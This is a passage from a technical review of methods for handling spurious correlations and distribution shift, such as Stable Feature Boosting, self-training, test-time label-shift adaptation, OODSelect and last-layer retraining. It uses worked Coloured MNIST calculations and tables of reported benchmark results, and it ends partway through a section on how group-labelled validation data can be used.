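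*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a better design for the question that Kim and colleagues asked. It also removes one group from the source, but its target contains all four. In its version of Waterbirds, the source lacks waterbirds on water, and the target has both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, so a model that always gives the same answer can't score 100% on the target.

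Ying and colleagues argue that DANN and similar methods can fail here because they match the missing group to a group the source does contain, for example waterbirds on water to landbirds on water. They call this "collapse". Their method estimates how common each of the four groups is in the target and adjusts the predictions accordingly. They assume that each group looks the same in source and target, and the method requires the background of every image but not the labels of the target images. In their experiments, it was more accurate than both the unchanged source classifier and a correction for only the frequency of the two labels.

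## When does unlabelled target data help after all?

Unlabelled target images can help when labelled data from several sources suggest which of two features has a stable relation to the label. The unlabelled images cannot show this on their own, but they can then show how much the other feature's relation to the label has changed. On Coloured MNIST, a classifier built this way can beat one that uses only shape.

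### From 75% to 90% on Coloured MNIST

Assume that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in the target, as in the two usual labelled sources, and that shape and colour still err independently of each other. Let *c* be colour's unknown agreement rate in the target. Shape and colour point to the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in a share

0.75*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*)

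of the images. Anyone can count this share without labels, and in the usual target it is 30%. Solving for *c* gives 0.1. Colour is wrong 90% of the time, so a model that predicts the opposite of what colour indicates is 90% accurate, compared with 75% for shape alone.

This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. It needs few images, because with 1,000 the standard error of *c* is about three percentage points. Unlike Kim and colleagues' mixtures of source estimates, it also allows *c* to fall far outside the sources' range of 80% to 90%.

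This depends on the assumption about shape. If shape has reversed instead of colour, the target images look exactly the same, and the model that predicts against colour is only 10% accurate. Smaller errors can matter too. Suppose shape is really 65% accurate in the target. Shape and colour then match in 38% of the images, and the equation gives *c* = 0.26. The model would rely on shape, because its assumed accuracy of 75% is slightly higher than the 74% calculated for reversed colour, and it would score 65% instead of 90%.

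Zhu and colleagues point out that domain-informed ERM can use an unlabelled test sample as its metadata. Given many labelled domains, some with reversed colours, a classifier could learn that a match rate of 30% means the colours are reversed. Neither of the two usual source domains is reversed, so here the classifier has to rely on the assumption about shape instead.

### Relearning the unstable feature

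Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, turn this idea into a general method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). They make three assumptions:

- The probability of the label given the stable features is the same in the sources and the target.
- Within each class of a given domain, the stable and unstable features are independent.
- The stable features predict the label in the target at least slightly better than chance.

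They prove that under these conditions, the stable classifier and enough unlabelled target data determine the best possible target classifier. On Coloured MNIST, the adaptation would go as follows:

1. Apply the stable classifier to every target image and keep its probability for label 1 as a soft pseudo-label. With shape as the stable feature, this is 75% or 25%.
2. Work out how often labels drawn with these probabilities would be right in each class. Call the two rates *ε*₀ and *ε*₁. Here both are 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.
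3. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone. For red target images, it learns a probability of 40% for label 1.
4. Correct this probability for the errors in the pseudo-labels. The corrected value is (0.4 + *ε*₀ − 1) / (*ε*₀ + *ε*₁ − 1) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 10%, the true share of red images with label 1.
5. Add the log-odds of the two classifiers and subtract the log-odds of label 1 in the target as a whole.

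The second classifier must not receive shape as an input. If it did, it could reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly from shape and would learn nothing about colour. A weak stable feature also requires more data, because as the accuracy of the pseudo-labels approaches chance, the denominator of the formula in step 4 approaches zero and magnifies any sampling error.

Eastwood and colleagues show that the independence assumption matters, using an example with two fair coins, one as the stable feature and one as the unstable feature. In one task, the label is 1 if both coins show heads. In another, it is 1 if the stable coin shows heads and the unstable coin shows tails. The two tasks have the same unlabelled data and the same relation between the stable coin and the label, but their best classifiers use the unstable coin in opposite ways.

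SFB usually learns its stable classifier from the labelled sources with an IRM penalty. It would therefore also wrongly rely on a feature that looks stable in those sources by chance. SFB also calibrates the stable classifier, adjusting its confidence so that, for example, predictions made with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time.

In a synthetic test, the stable feature was 75% accurate in every domain, while the unstable feature was 95% and 70% accurate in the two source domains and 10% accurate in the target. ERM scored 9.9% on the target, while SFB scored 74.7% before adaptation and 89.2% after. Eastwood and colleagues tuned the methods on a separate domain where the unstable feature was 60% accurate, so the result needed no target labels.

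On Coloured MNIST itself, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled target data. Here, however, the penalty strength was chosen with labelled target data, as is common for this dataset, and only the settings for the adaptation step were chosen with source data. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to use colour from a stable classifier, but not that the stable classifier could have been found without target labels.

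Another comparison uses ordinary self-training, with all layers updated, on models first trained with ERM or IRM. The table shows accuracy in percent for three targets.

| Colour agreement in the target | ERM | ERM, then self-training | IRM | IRM, then self-training | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 9.9 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

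On the reversed target, self-training makes the ERM model worse and the IRM model much better, so the starting classifier matters more than the adaptation method. SFB's main advantage over self-training from IRM appears when colour is useless, where self-training lowers the score by 6.4 points and SFB stays close to IRM.

Gains are smaller on less artificial data. On PACS, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in each of the four domains, with settings chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation. On Camelyon17, SFB scored 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for both ERM and IRM. Eastwood and colleagues expect SFB to help only where a stable classifier already beats ERM. A lower learning rate and early stopping raised ERM on Camelyon17 from about 70% to about 90%, a much larger gain than SFB's.

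### Re-estimating how common each group is

If the source data include labels for the spurious attribute, several sources are no longer necessary. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, assume that images within each group look the same in source and target, and that only the frequencies of the groups change. Ying and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for their missing group. The method, test-time label-shift adaptation, has four steps:

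1. Train a model on the source to predict the whole group, meaning the label *y* together with the attribute *z*, and calibrate its probabilities *p*_s(*y*, *z*|*x*).
2. Count how common each group is in the source, which gives *p*_s(*y*, *z*).
3. Estimate the group frequencies *π*(*y*, *z*) in the target. Start from the source frequencies, compute group probabilities for every target image, use their averages as the new frequencies, and repeat until they settle.
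4. Predict the label with the highest total probability over all values of the attribute.

Steps 3 and 4 both use the same formula for the group probabilities of a target image:

*p*_t(*y*, *z*|*x*) ∝ *p*_s(*y*, *z*|*x*) · *π*(*y*, *z*) / *p*_s(*y*, *z*)

On the standard Coloured MNIST, with the 90% domain as the only source, the procedure would start from an estimate that 90% of red images have label 1. But only 30% of the red target images show a high digit, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate if digits of each class look as they did in the source. The estimate drops to 81%, 69% and 56% in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 10%, the same answer as before. Ordinary pseudo-labelling would instead use the initial 90% estimate to create training labels, and training on them would reinforce it.

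Sun and colleagues trained models on a version of Coloured MNIST with a strong link between digit and colour, and tested them on 21 targets that ranged from the same link to its complete reversal. ERM's AUROC fell steadily as the target moved away from the source, while the AUROC of models designed to ignore colour stayed about level. The adapted model did at least as well as either, and it gained most where colour was most informative, whichever way the link ran. With 512 unlabelled images, it came close to a model given the true group frequencies. The researchers found much the same pattern on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex.

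These experiments vary only the group frequencies, as the method assumes. Four standard benchmarks are less favourable to it. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Largest group's share, source | Largest group's share, target | ERM | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% | 39% | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| CelebA | 44% | 49% | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| MultiNLI | 49% | 49% | 82.7 | 82.6 |
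| CivilComments | 55% | 65% | 88.0 | 85.0 |

Adaptation clearly helped only on Waterbirds, where the group frequencies changed most. On CelebA and MultiNLI there was little to adapt to. On CivilComments the largest group became even larger, which favours ERM because ERM already gives common groups the most weight. Sun and colleagues also report competitive worst-group accuracies, but they measured these before the model adapted to the target, so the results don't show that unlabelled data helps.

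The method would probably fail if a new hospital also stained its slides differently, because images within a group would no longer look the same. Listing more attributes makes the assumption more plausible, but each one multiplies the number of groups and needs its own labels in the source. A preliminary experiment suggests that labelling a small part of the source may be enough, because worst-group accuracy remained good when up to 90% of the attribute labels were missing.

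### When self-training drops a spurious feature

Self-training can also stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature without anyone identifying that feature. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) study target domains where the spurious feature is independent of both the label and the core feature. Their algorithm adjusts a source classifier to make its predictions on unlabelled target data more confident. They show that this is equivalent to pseudo-labelling in which the model relabels the data after every update.

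The analysis uses a linear classifier, which adds up the features' contributions to get a score and predicts the label from its sign. The loss for an example is e^(−|score|), so it is low when the score is far from zero. Suppose the core feature contributes +2 or −2 to the score and colour contributes +1 or −1. If colour is unrelated to the label, half the scores have size 3 and half have size 1, and the average loss is 0.21. Without colour, every score has size 2 and the loss is 0.14. Colour raises the loss more when it shrinks a score than it lowers it when it enlarges one, so training reduces the weight on colour.

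This works only for examples that the core feature already places well away from zero. If the core feature contributes nothing, colour lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training puts more weight on colour. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the initial classifier is fairly accurate on the target and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature. They also assume that the core feature forms well-separated clusters without abrupt edges. Otherwise, most examples could be so far from zero that they hardly affect training, while a few uncertain ones increase the weight on the spurious feature. They prove that, under these assumptions, the weight on the spurious feature shrinks towards zero.

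They tested the idea with neural networks on data where colour was informative in the source but not in the target. On a CelebA gender prediction task where hair colour matched gender perfectly in the source, self-training raised target accuracy from 81% to 88%. On a ten-class Coloured MNIST task, it raised accuracy from 82% to 91% when colour matched the label in 95% of source images. When colour matched in 97%, self-training instead lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

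The theorem does not cover a target in which the correlation reverses, but we can calculate the loss in the same way. Suppose the core feature is always right and colour conflicts with it in 90% of target images. If the core feature contributes 2 and colour contributes 1, the loss is 0.34. Removing colour lowers it to 0.14, and using colour in reverse lowers it to 0.08. Self-training therefore moves towards using colour in reverse, which is correct for this target.

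If colour contributes 2 and the core feature 1, the losses are the same, but the roles are swapped. Training now learns to use the *core* feature in reverse, and the model's predictions follow colour, which is right for only 10% of the images. Because the loss contains no labels, it doesn't distinguish between the two features, and the predictions end up following whichever one dominates at the start. This fits Eastwood and colleagues' results on the reversed target, where self-training ended at 9.9% accuracy when it started from an ERM model and 87.2% when it started from an IRM model.

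Their target with random colours is closer to the case in Chen and colleagues' theorem, yet self-training lowered the IRM model's accuracy there from 69.9% to 63.5%. Label noise may explain the drop. With 25% of the labels flipped, a model that uses shape should be only about 75% confident, which leaves its scores close to zero, where extra weight on colour lowers the loss.

### More balanced unlabelled data can be less useful

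Chen and colleagues' results suggest collecting unlabelled data in which the spurious correlation is absent. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, find a complication. They study a setting where a weak teacher model learns from labelled data and then labels new data for a stronger pretrained student model. The teacher stays fixed, as in one round of Noisy Student.

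Let *η*_ℓ be the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data, *η*_u its share of the unlabelled data, and *η*_t its share of the test data. They analyse a regression problem in which both models have features that are sufficient for the task. If the two models represent the group attribute in unrelated ways and unlabelled data are plentiful, the errors due to group imbalance are proportional to

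(*η*_t − *η*_ℓ)² for the teacher and (*η*_u − *η*_ℓ)² for the student.

For a teacher trained on data with a 5% minority share and tested on balanced groups, the term is (0.50 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20. The student's term is zero if its unlabelled data also have a 5% minority share, but it rises to 0.20 if those data are balanced, and the student then loses this advantage over its teacher. A likely reason is that the teacher labels minority examples poorly, so a student that sees more of them has more mistakes to copy.

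Liu and colleagues found the same tendency on Waterbirds and three other image datasets when they trained only the last layer of pretrained networks. With a teacher trained on balanced data, the student gained more when the unlabelled data contained more minority examples, but with a teacher trained on the original skewed data, it gained less as the unlabelled data became more balanced. This held for average and worst-group accuracy.

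Chen and colleagues' results may differ because their model relabels the data after every update. An improvement in the model then also improves the labels, whereas a fixed teacher repeats its mistakes. Liu and colleagues partly fix this by retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less severely. When the teacher's data were skewed and the unlabelled data balanced, this selection removed proportionally more minority examples. The method needs no group labels and, averaged over model pairs and both kinds of mismatch, improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 21% relative to ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

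### Why contrastive pre-training can help without alignment

Contrastive pre-training uses target images before any labels are introduced. It creates two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains a network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. The next step is to train a classifier on the labelled source data. SwAV, a closely related method, did well on Camelyon17.

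Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue in *Connect, Not Collapse* that this can work even though source and target features remain easy to tell apart, as long as class and domain vary along separate directions. Take a simple case with two classes, A and B, in two domains. Let *α* measure how often alterations make images of the same class but different domains look alike, *β* the same for images of different classes in one domain, and *γ* for images that differ in both. Besides staying constant, a feature can follow three patterns across the four combinations of class and domain, and training selects for patterns with a higher score.

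| Pattern | Source A | Source B | Target A | Target B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | + | − | + | − | *α* − *β* − *γ* |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | *β* − *α* − *γ* |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | *γ* − *α* − *β* |

If the network has room for two of these patterns, it drops the mixed one whenever *α* and *β* are both larger than *γ*. This condition is plausible for photographs and sketches, because a photographed dog resembles both a sketched dog and a photographed horse more than a sketched dog resembles a photographed horse. A source classifier then uses the class pattern, which also works in the target. If *α* is the smallest of the three, the network keeps the mixed pattern and drops the class pattern, and the source classifier misclassifies every target image.

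The argument does not apply to spurious attributes. A domain feature is harmless to the source classifier because it has the same value for every source image, so it cannot help predict their labels. But colour in Coloured MNIST varies within the source and predicts the label better than shape does. Even if pre-training separates colour and shape perfectly, a classifier trained on the source labels will rely on colour and score 10% on the reversed target.

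Pre-training could still help on data like Waterbirds if it made the bird's shape easier to use, since the core feature there is the better predictor but harder to learn. The result also depends on how images are altered during pre-training. Random recolouring would remove colour from the features and force the classifier to use shape, but this works only because someone has decided in advance that colour is irrelevant.

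## Can the benchmarks show when plain training fails?

No method in DomainBed beat ERM by more than a percentage point on average, and most adaptation methods did worse than ERM on WILDS 2.0. One possible explanation is that spurious correlations seldom do much harm outside artificial datasets. Another is that the benchmarks contain few shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model relying on a shortcut, in which case ERM's results there are weak evidence about shortcuts. The universal Bayes classifier of Zhu and colleagues is a further explanation, compatible with either. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the source and target accuracy of many models.

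### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined how closely accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on source data. The procedure is simple:

1. Train many models on the same source data, with different architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of data and training times.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out source data and on the target.
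3. Transform both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 85%.
4. Plot each model as a point and compute the correlation across models.

The models show accuracy on the line if there is a positive number *a* and a small tolerance *ε* such that, for every model,

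|Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − *a* · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy)| ≤ *ε*

If *a* is negative, better models on the source are worse on the target, a pattern known as accuracy on the inverse line.

Miller and colleagues found strong positive correlations on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (two standard collections of labelled photographs), FMoW's satellite images, iWildCam's animal photographs, and an artificial task about the position of objects. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. They note that the relation is more precise than adaptation theory suggests. For example, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives only an upper limit on target error, so two models with the same source error could have very different target errors.

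A simple case shows how an exact line can arise. Suppose the features of two classes follow normal distributions centred on *μ* and −*μ*, with the same spread *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *w* then has accuracy

Φ( *w*·*μ* / (*σ*‖*w*‖) )

If the target differs from the source only in having twice the spread, every classifier's transformed accuracy halves. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the source has 84.1% on the target, and one with 84.1% has 69.1%. All linear classifiers then lie on one straight line. Miller and colleagues propose a theory of this kind, in which changes in the covariance of the data affect how strongly source and target accuracy are correlated.

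Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. If models often gained source accuracy from shortcuts that fail in the target, some of the best source models should do badly there, and the points should scatter or slope downwards. If spurious correlations are uncommon, the practical advice would be to raise source accuracy as far as possible, which ERM already does.

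### When a shift penalises a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not change spurious correlations enough to affect accuracy on the target. On such a benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well, and removing shortcuts gives no advantage in accuracy.

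According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, a reliable test requires the spurious correlation in the target either to reverse or to become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. A calculation on Coloured MNIST illustrates that weakening can be enough. It compares three models that all follow shape when shape and colour agree. When the two conflict, the first follows shape, the second follows each half the time, and the third follows colour. Their accuracies on the pooled training domains are 75%, 80% and 85%. The table shows their accuracies on three possible targets.

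| Colour agreement in the target | Follows shape | Half and half | Follows colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

In the first target, colour predicts the label less well than in training but still better than shape, so the models that use colour most do best. Source and target accuracy therefore rise together even though a spurious correlation has changed. In the second target, colour still predicts the label better than chance but less well than shape, and the order of the models reverses. The order switches when colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, which is the agreement rate of shape. In the usual target, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, far below that threshold, so Coloured MNIST satisfies the condition by construction.

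When a shift penalises a shortcut in this way, a strong positive correlation should not appear, so a benchmark that has one probably fails this condition.

The inference is less safe for a dataset like Waterbirds, where the bird in principle determines the label, so relying on the background lowers accuracy on both the source and the target. A model that always classifies by the bird would have 100% accuracy on both. One that classifies by the background in half of the images where the two conflict would have 97.5% on the training distribution and 75% on the balanced test set, and one that always classifies by the background would have 95% and 50%. Source and target accuracy rise together, but a five-point difference on the source corresponds to a fifty-point difference on the target. This calculation is idealised, and real models also differ in how well they recognise birds. But it shows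 that the correlation can be positive even when relying on a shortcut greatly reduces target accuracy, so it would be a mistake to discard a dataset because of the correlation without also checking the size of the drop.

### What the audit found

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of the leading benchmarks. They recommend that researchers prioritise benchmarks without it.

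Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the audit, describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can miss undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need the model. If a second hospital's X-rays also came mostly from treated patients, the tube would work as a clue there too, and a test at that hospital would not expose the problem.

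*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Salaudeen with an otherwise different team, reports correlations for individual datasets, based on 710 to 4,200 trained models for each. On the complete target data, the correlation between transformed accuracies was 0.81 for PACS, 0.89 for Terra Incognita and 0.95 for VLCS, three of the DomainBed datasets. For Camelyon17, with two hospitals treated as separate targets, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. These are all strong positive correlations, so by the audit's criterion none of the datasets is a good test of robustness to shortcuts.

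CivilComments had a correlation of 0.98, although it has a known spurious attribute. Stanford HAI reports that the audit still found spurious correlations to be a concern in that dataset. Both findings can be true if the harm affects only some comments and doesn't show in the average over all of them. The later study was designed to test this.

The strength of the correlation also depends on the choice of models. If they all rely on a shortcut equally and differ only in general skill, the plot shows just the effect of skill. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a more diverse set of models revealed other patterns on some real datasets. Differences between model collections may also explain why the correlation on Camelyon17 was weaker in the experiments of Miller and colleagues.

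### Searching for the hidden failures

OODSelect, the method of Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, looks for a subset of the target data on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy:

1. Train the models on the source and measure their accuracy on held-out source data.
2. Record, for every model and every target example, whether the model classifies it correctly.
3. Give each target example *j* a weight *s*_j between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it belongs to the subset.
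4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + *λ* · (*S* − Σ_j *s*_j)²

Here *S* is the desired size of the subset, and *λ* determines how strictly the method enforces it. The accuracies are again on the transformed scale. The models stay fixed while the method chooses which examples to score them on.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as "accuracy on the inverse line" and one between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they report and its correlation. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies cannot determine the result.

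| Target | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fifth collection | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
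| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding, with four collections as the source and a fifth as the target. Its result is the most striking, with a correlation of −0.97 even on a subset of 40,000 images, more than half of the target. PACS is at the other extreme, which fits its grouping with the datasets that mainly have new kinds of input.

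Some of these sizes may be below the true limit. For CivilComments, the next size tested after 25,000 was 50,000, where the correlation was 0.98, so the limit could lie anywhere between the two. The search can also miss good subsets. For hospital 4, it found no inverse relation with 2,500 patches (correlation 0.07), but it found one with 1,000 patches (−0.91) and with 5,000 (−0.99).

### Checks on the subsets

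A search over thousands of examples could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues split the models at random. They used 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose the best search configuration, and the last 20% only to compute the correlations they report. A chance correlation in the first group of models should not recur in the last.

Related architectures might still make the same mistakes, so another version of the analysis kept each family of architectures, such as ResNets, on only one side of the division. In the example given for this check, chest X-rays, the inverse relation weakened but did not disappear.

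They compared the selected subsets with three alternatives. Random subsets keep the positive correlation of the full target, for example 0.84 for 40,000 chest X-rays. Small subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly have correlations near zero, presumably because hardly any model classifies any of them correctly. With 40,000 chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.64 for the hardest images and −0.97 for the selected ones, so general difficulty does not explain the result for the large selected subsets. Choosing the images farthest from the source in CLIP's feature space also often gives positive correlations, which suggests that the failures are not simply due to unfamiliar inputs.

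The rank correlations that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use to check for outliers do not fully support their claim that their conclusions are unchanged. For hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation of the largest subset is positive, so a few models with unusual accuracies may be producing the inverse line in those two cases.

Evidence about what the subsets contain is also thin. In the chest X-rays, one category of lung-lining conditions is more common in the subset than in the full target (68% against 61%), and the mix of patients by sex and race differs too. Most of the other datasets have no such records. For three of them, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had language and vision models describe what sets the subset apart, but they concede that the results were inconsistent. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS is a collection of everyday photographs.

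### How much the size of a subset means

Even if a subset contains 77% of the target data, better models did not necessarily do worse on 77% of the images. Examples that every model classifies correctly add the same amount to every model's accuracy, so including them makes the subset larger but hardly changes the correlation.

Suppose a target has 100 images, and model A is more accurate on the source than model B. Both models are right on 60 of the images. On another 30, A is right 27 times and B 12 times. On the last 10, A is right twice and B 8 times. Over all 100 images, A is 89% accurate and B is 80% accurate. Without the group of 30, A is still 89% accurate but B is 97% accurate, so the inverse subset has 70 images even though A does worse on only 10 of them.

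Those 10 images might not involve a shortcut, either. If they were mislabelled in a two-class task, the more accurate model would disagree with the labels more often and score lower. The comparison with the hardest examples does not fully rule this out, because label errors could produce the correlations of −0.30 to −0.44 found in subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 of the hardest chest X-rays. The selected subsets of the same sizes had correlations of −0.95 or below, so label errors are unlikely to be the only cause.

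A correlation also gives the direction of an effect but not its size. If target accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point for each point gained in source accuracy, the correlation could still be close to −1. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note that the slope differs between datasets. All models stay above chance on the Camelyon17 subsets, while some are near or below chance on Terra Incognita.

OODSelect therefore shows that averages can conceal systematic failures, most convincingly on the chest X-rays and CivilComments. It does not show how common these failures are or that shortcuts cause all of them. An earlier version of the abstract states that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of aggregation, but the version in the conference proceedings states only that it can be one.

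### The case for the average

Someone deploying a classifier may reasonably reply that a correlation which holds across the whole target is not spurious there. If a clue works for the new hospital's patients as a whole, a model that uses it will make fewer errors. On this view, ERM's good record on the standard benchmarks is evidence about the shifts that people actually meet, because nobody designed the benchmarks' shifts to defeat a shortcut. A subset selected for failure gives no estimate of how often failure occurs.

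Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that some harmful associations, such as the link between occupation and gender, are so widespread that they persist in every dataset collected from the real world. A model that uses this link can do well on average in any number of new domains and still be wrong more often about people who do not fit the pattern.

Part of this dispute is about whose errors count. Average accuracy suits a user who cares about the total number of errors, and subset or worst-group accuracy suits one who must not fail on a particular kind of case. The other part is empirical and depends on how common each kind of deployment is, as Coloured MNIST shows. If colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in most deployments and 10% of the time in the rest, a model that follows colour has higher average accuracy than one that follows shape as long as the low-agreement deployments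 make up less than about 13% of the total. If they make up 10%, the colour model averages 77.5% and the shape model 75%, but the colour model is right only 10% of the time in the low-agreement deployments.

### What would decide between the two readings

The most direct evidence would be a count of how often correlations reverse or collapse in real deployments. Ruling out a true rate of 13% or more at the 5% significance level would take 22 randomly chosen deployments with no reversal or collapse. The standard benchmarks have only a few target domains each, and these are not a random sample.

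Benchmarks could also vary the strength of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) points out that most of them use a fixed degree of shift for each dataset, which can lead to overestimates or underestimates of robustness. In the Coloured MNIST calculation above, the colour rule would do better on a target with 80% colour agreement, but the shape rule would do better at 60%. Testing on a series of targets would show where the better rule changes, and a practitioner could then judge which side of that point the expected deployment falls on. The choice of training domains matters just as much. In Salaudeen and Koyejo's Coloured MNIST experiments, a reversed target was a much milder test once the training data included another reversed domain.

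The next step for the subsets OODSelect has already found would be to identify an attribute the examples share, collect new examples with and without it, and check whether models that do better on the source data still do worse on the new examples. Removing or changing the attribute in the same images would test whether it causes the errors.

It is also unclear whether any alternative to ERM would do better on these subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues varied architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters but did not compare domain generalisation methods. Others can make that comparison because the subsets are public, but reusing the same images and models would bias it. The researchers selected examples on which these models fail, so a method that makes different mistakes would look better on them even if it were no more accurate overall. A fair test would need new images of the same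 kind and newly trained ERM models, with the rule for choosing each method's settings fixed in advance.

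## How far do pretrained models and a few target labels change the answer?

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network with ERM on each of three versions of the dataset, then tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

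| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% (the standard dataset) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The model in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassifies most of its worst group. But against a grey background, it classifies the birds almost as well as the model trained on balanced data.

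The last layer of a network computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird therefore contributes to the prediction, but a misleading background can outweigh it.

On Coloured MNIST we can calculate the weights. With shape and colour coded as ±1, the best classifier for the pooled source data computes

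1.10 · shape + 1.73 · colour

and predicts label 1 if the result is positive. (The weights are the log-odds of the agreement rates, ln(0.75/0.25) and ln(0.85/0.15).) When the two conflict, colour wins. If someone refits the weights on data where colour is unrelated to the label, colour's weight drops to zero and accuracy is 75% in every domain. If they refit them on labelled images from the reversed target, colour's weight becomes −2.20 and accuracy there rises to 90%. The features stay the same in both cases.

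### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turn this into a method, Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train a network on the whole training set with ERM. This needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. From separate data with group labels, draw a random set in which every group is as large as the smallest one.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features.
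5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

Each balanced set has 532 images on Waterbirds (4 × 133) and 728 on CelebA (4 × 182), going by the validation group sizes in Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. The table compares the method's results with those of ERM and GroupDRO, in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: new last layer | Worst group: GroupDRO | Average: ERM | Average: new last layer |
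|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

GroupDRO does about equally well overall, but it needs group labels for the whole training set. The averages again weight each group by its share of the training data. On data resembling the Waterbirds training set, the error rate roughly triples, from 1.9% to 5.8%.

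Refitting the last layer also works better with examples that the network was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted it on balanced examples from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. It reached 89.0% when they left blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer. They attribute the difference to the network producing different features for rare examples it has trained on than for new ones, which fits the idea that ERM memorises rare examples.

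### What the same labels buy in other uses

Someone with a small group-labelled validation set can also use it to choose settings or train more of the network. The next table again shows worst-group accuracy, combining Kirichenko and colleagues' results with Idrissi and colleagues' results for tuned ERM.

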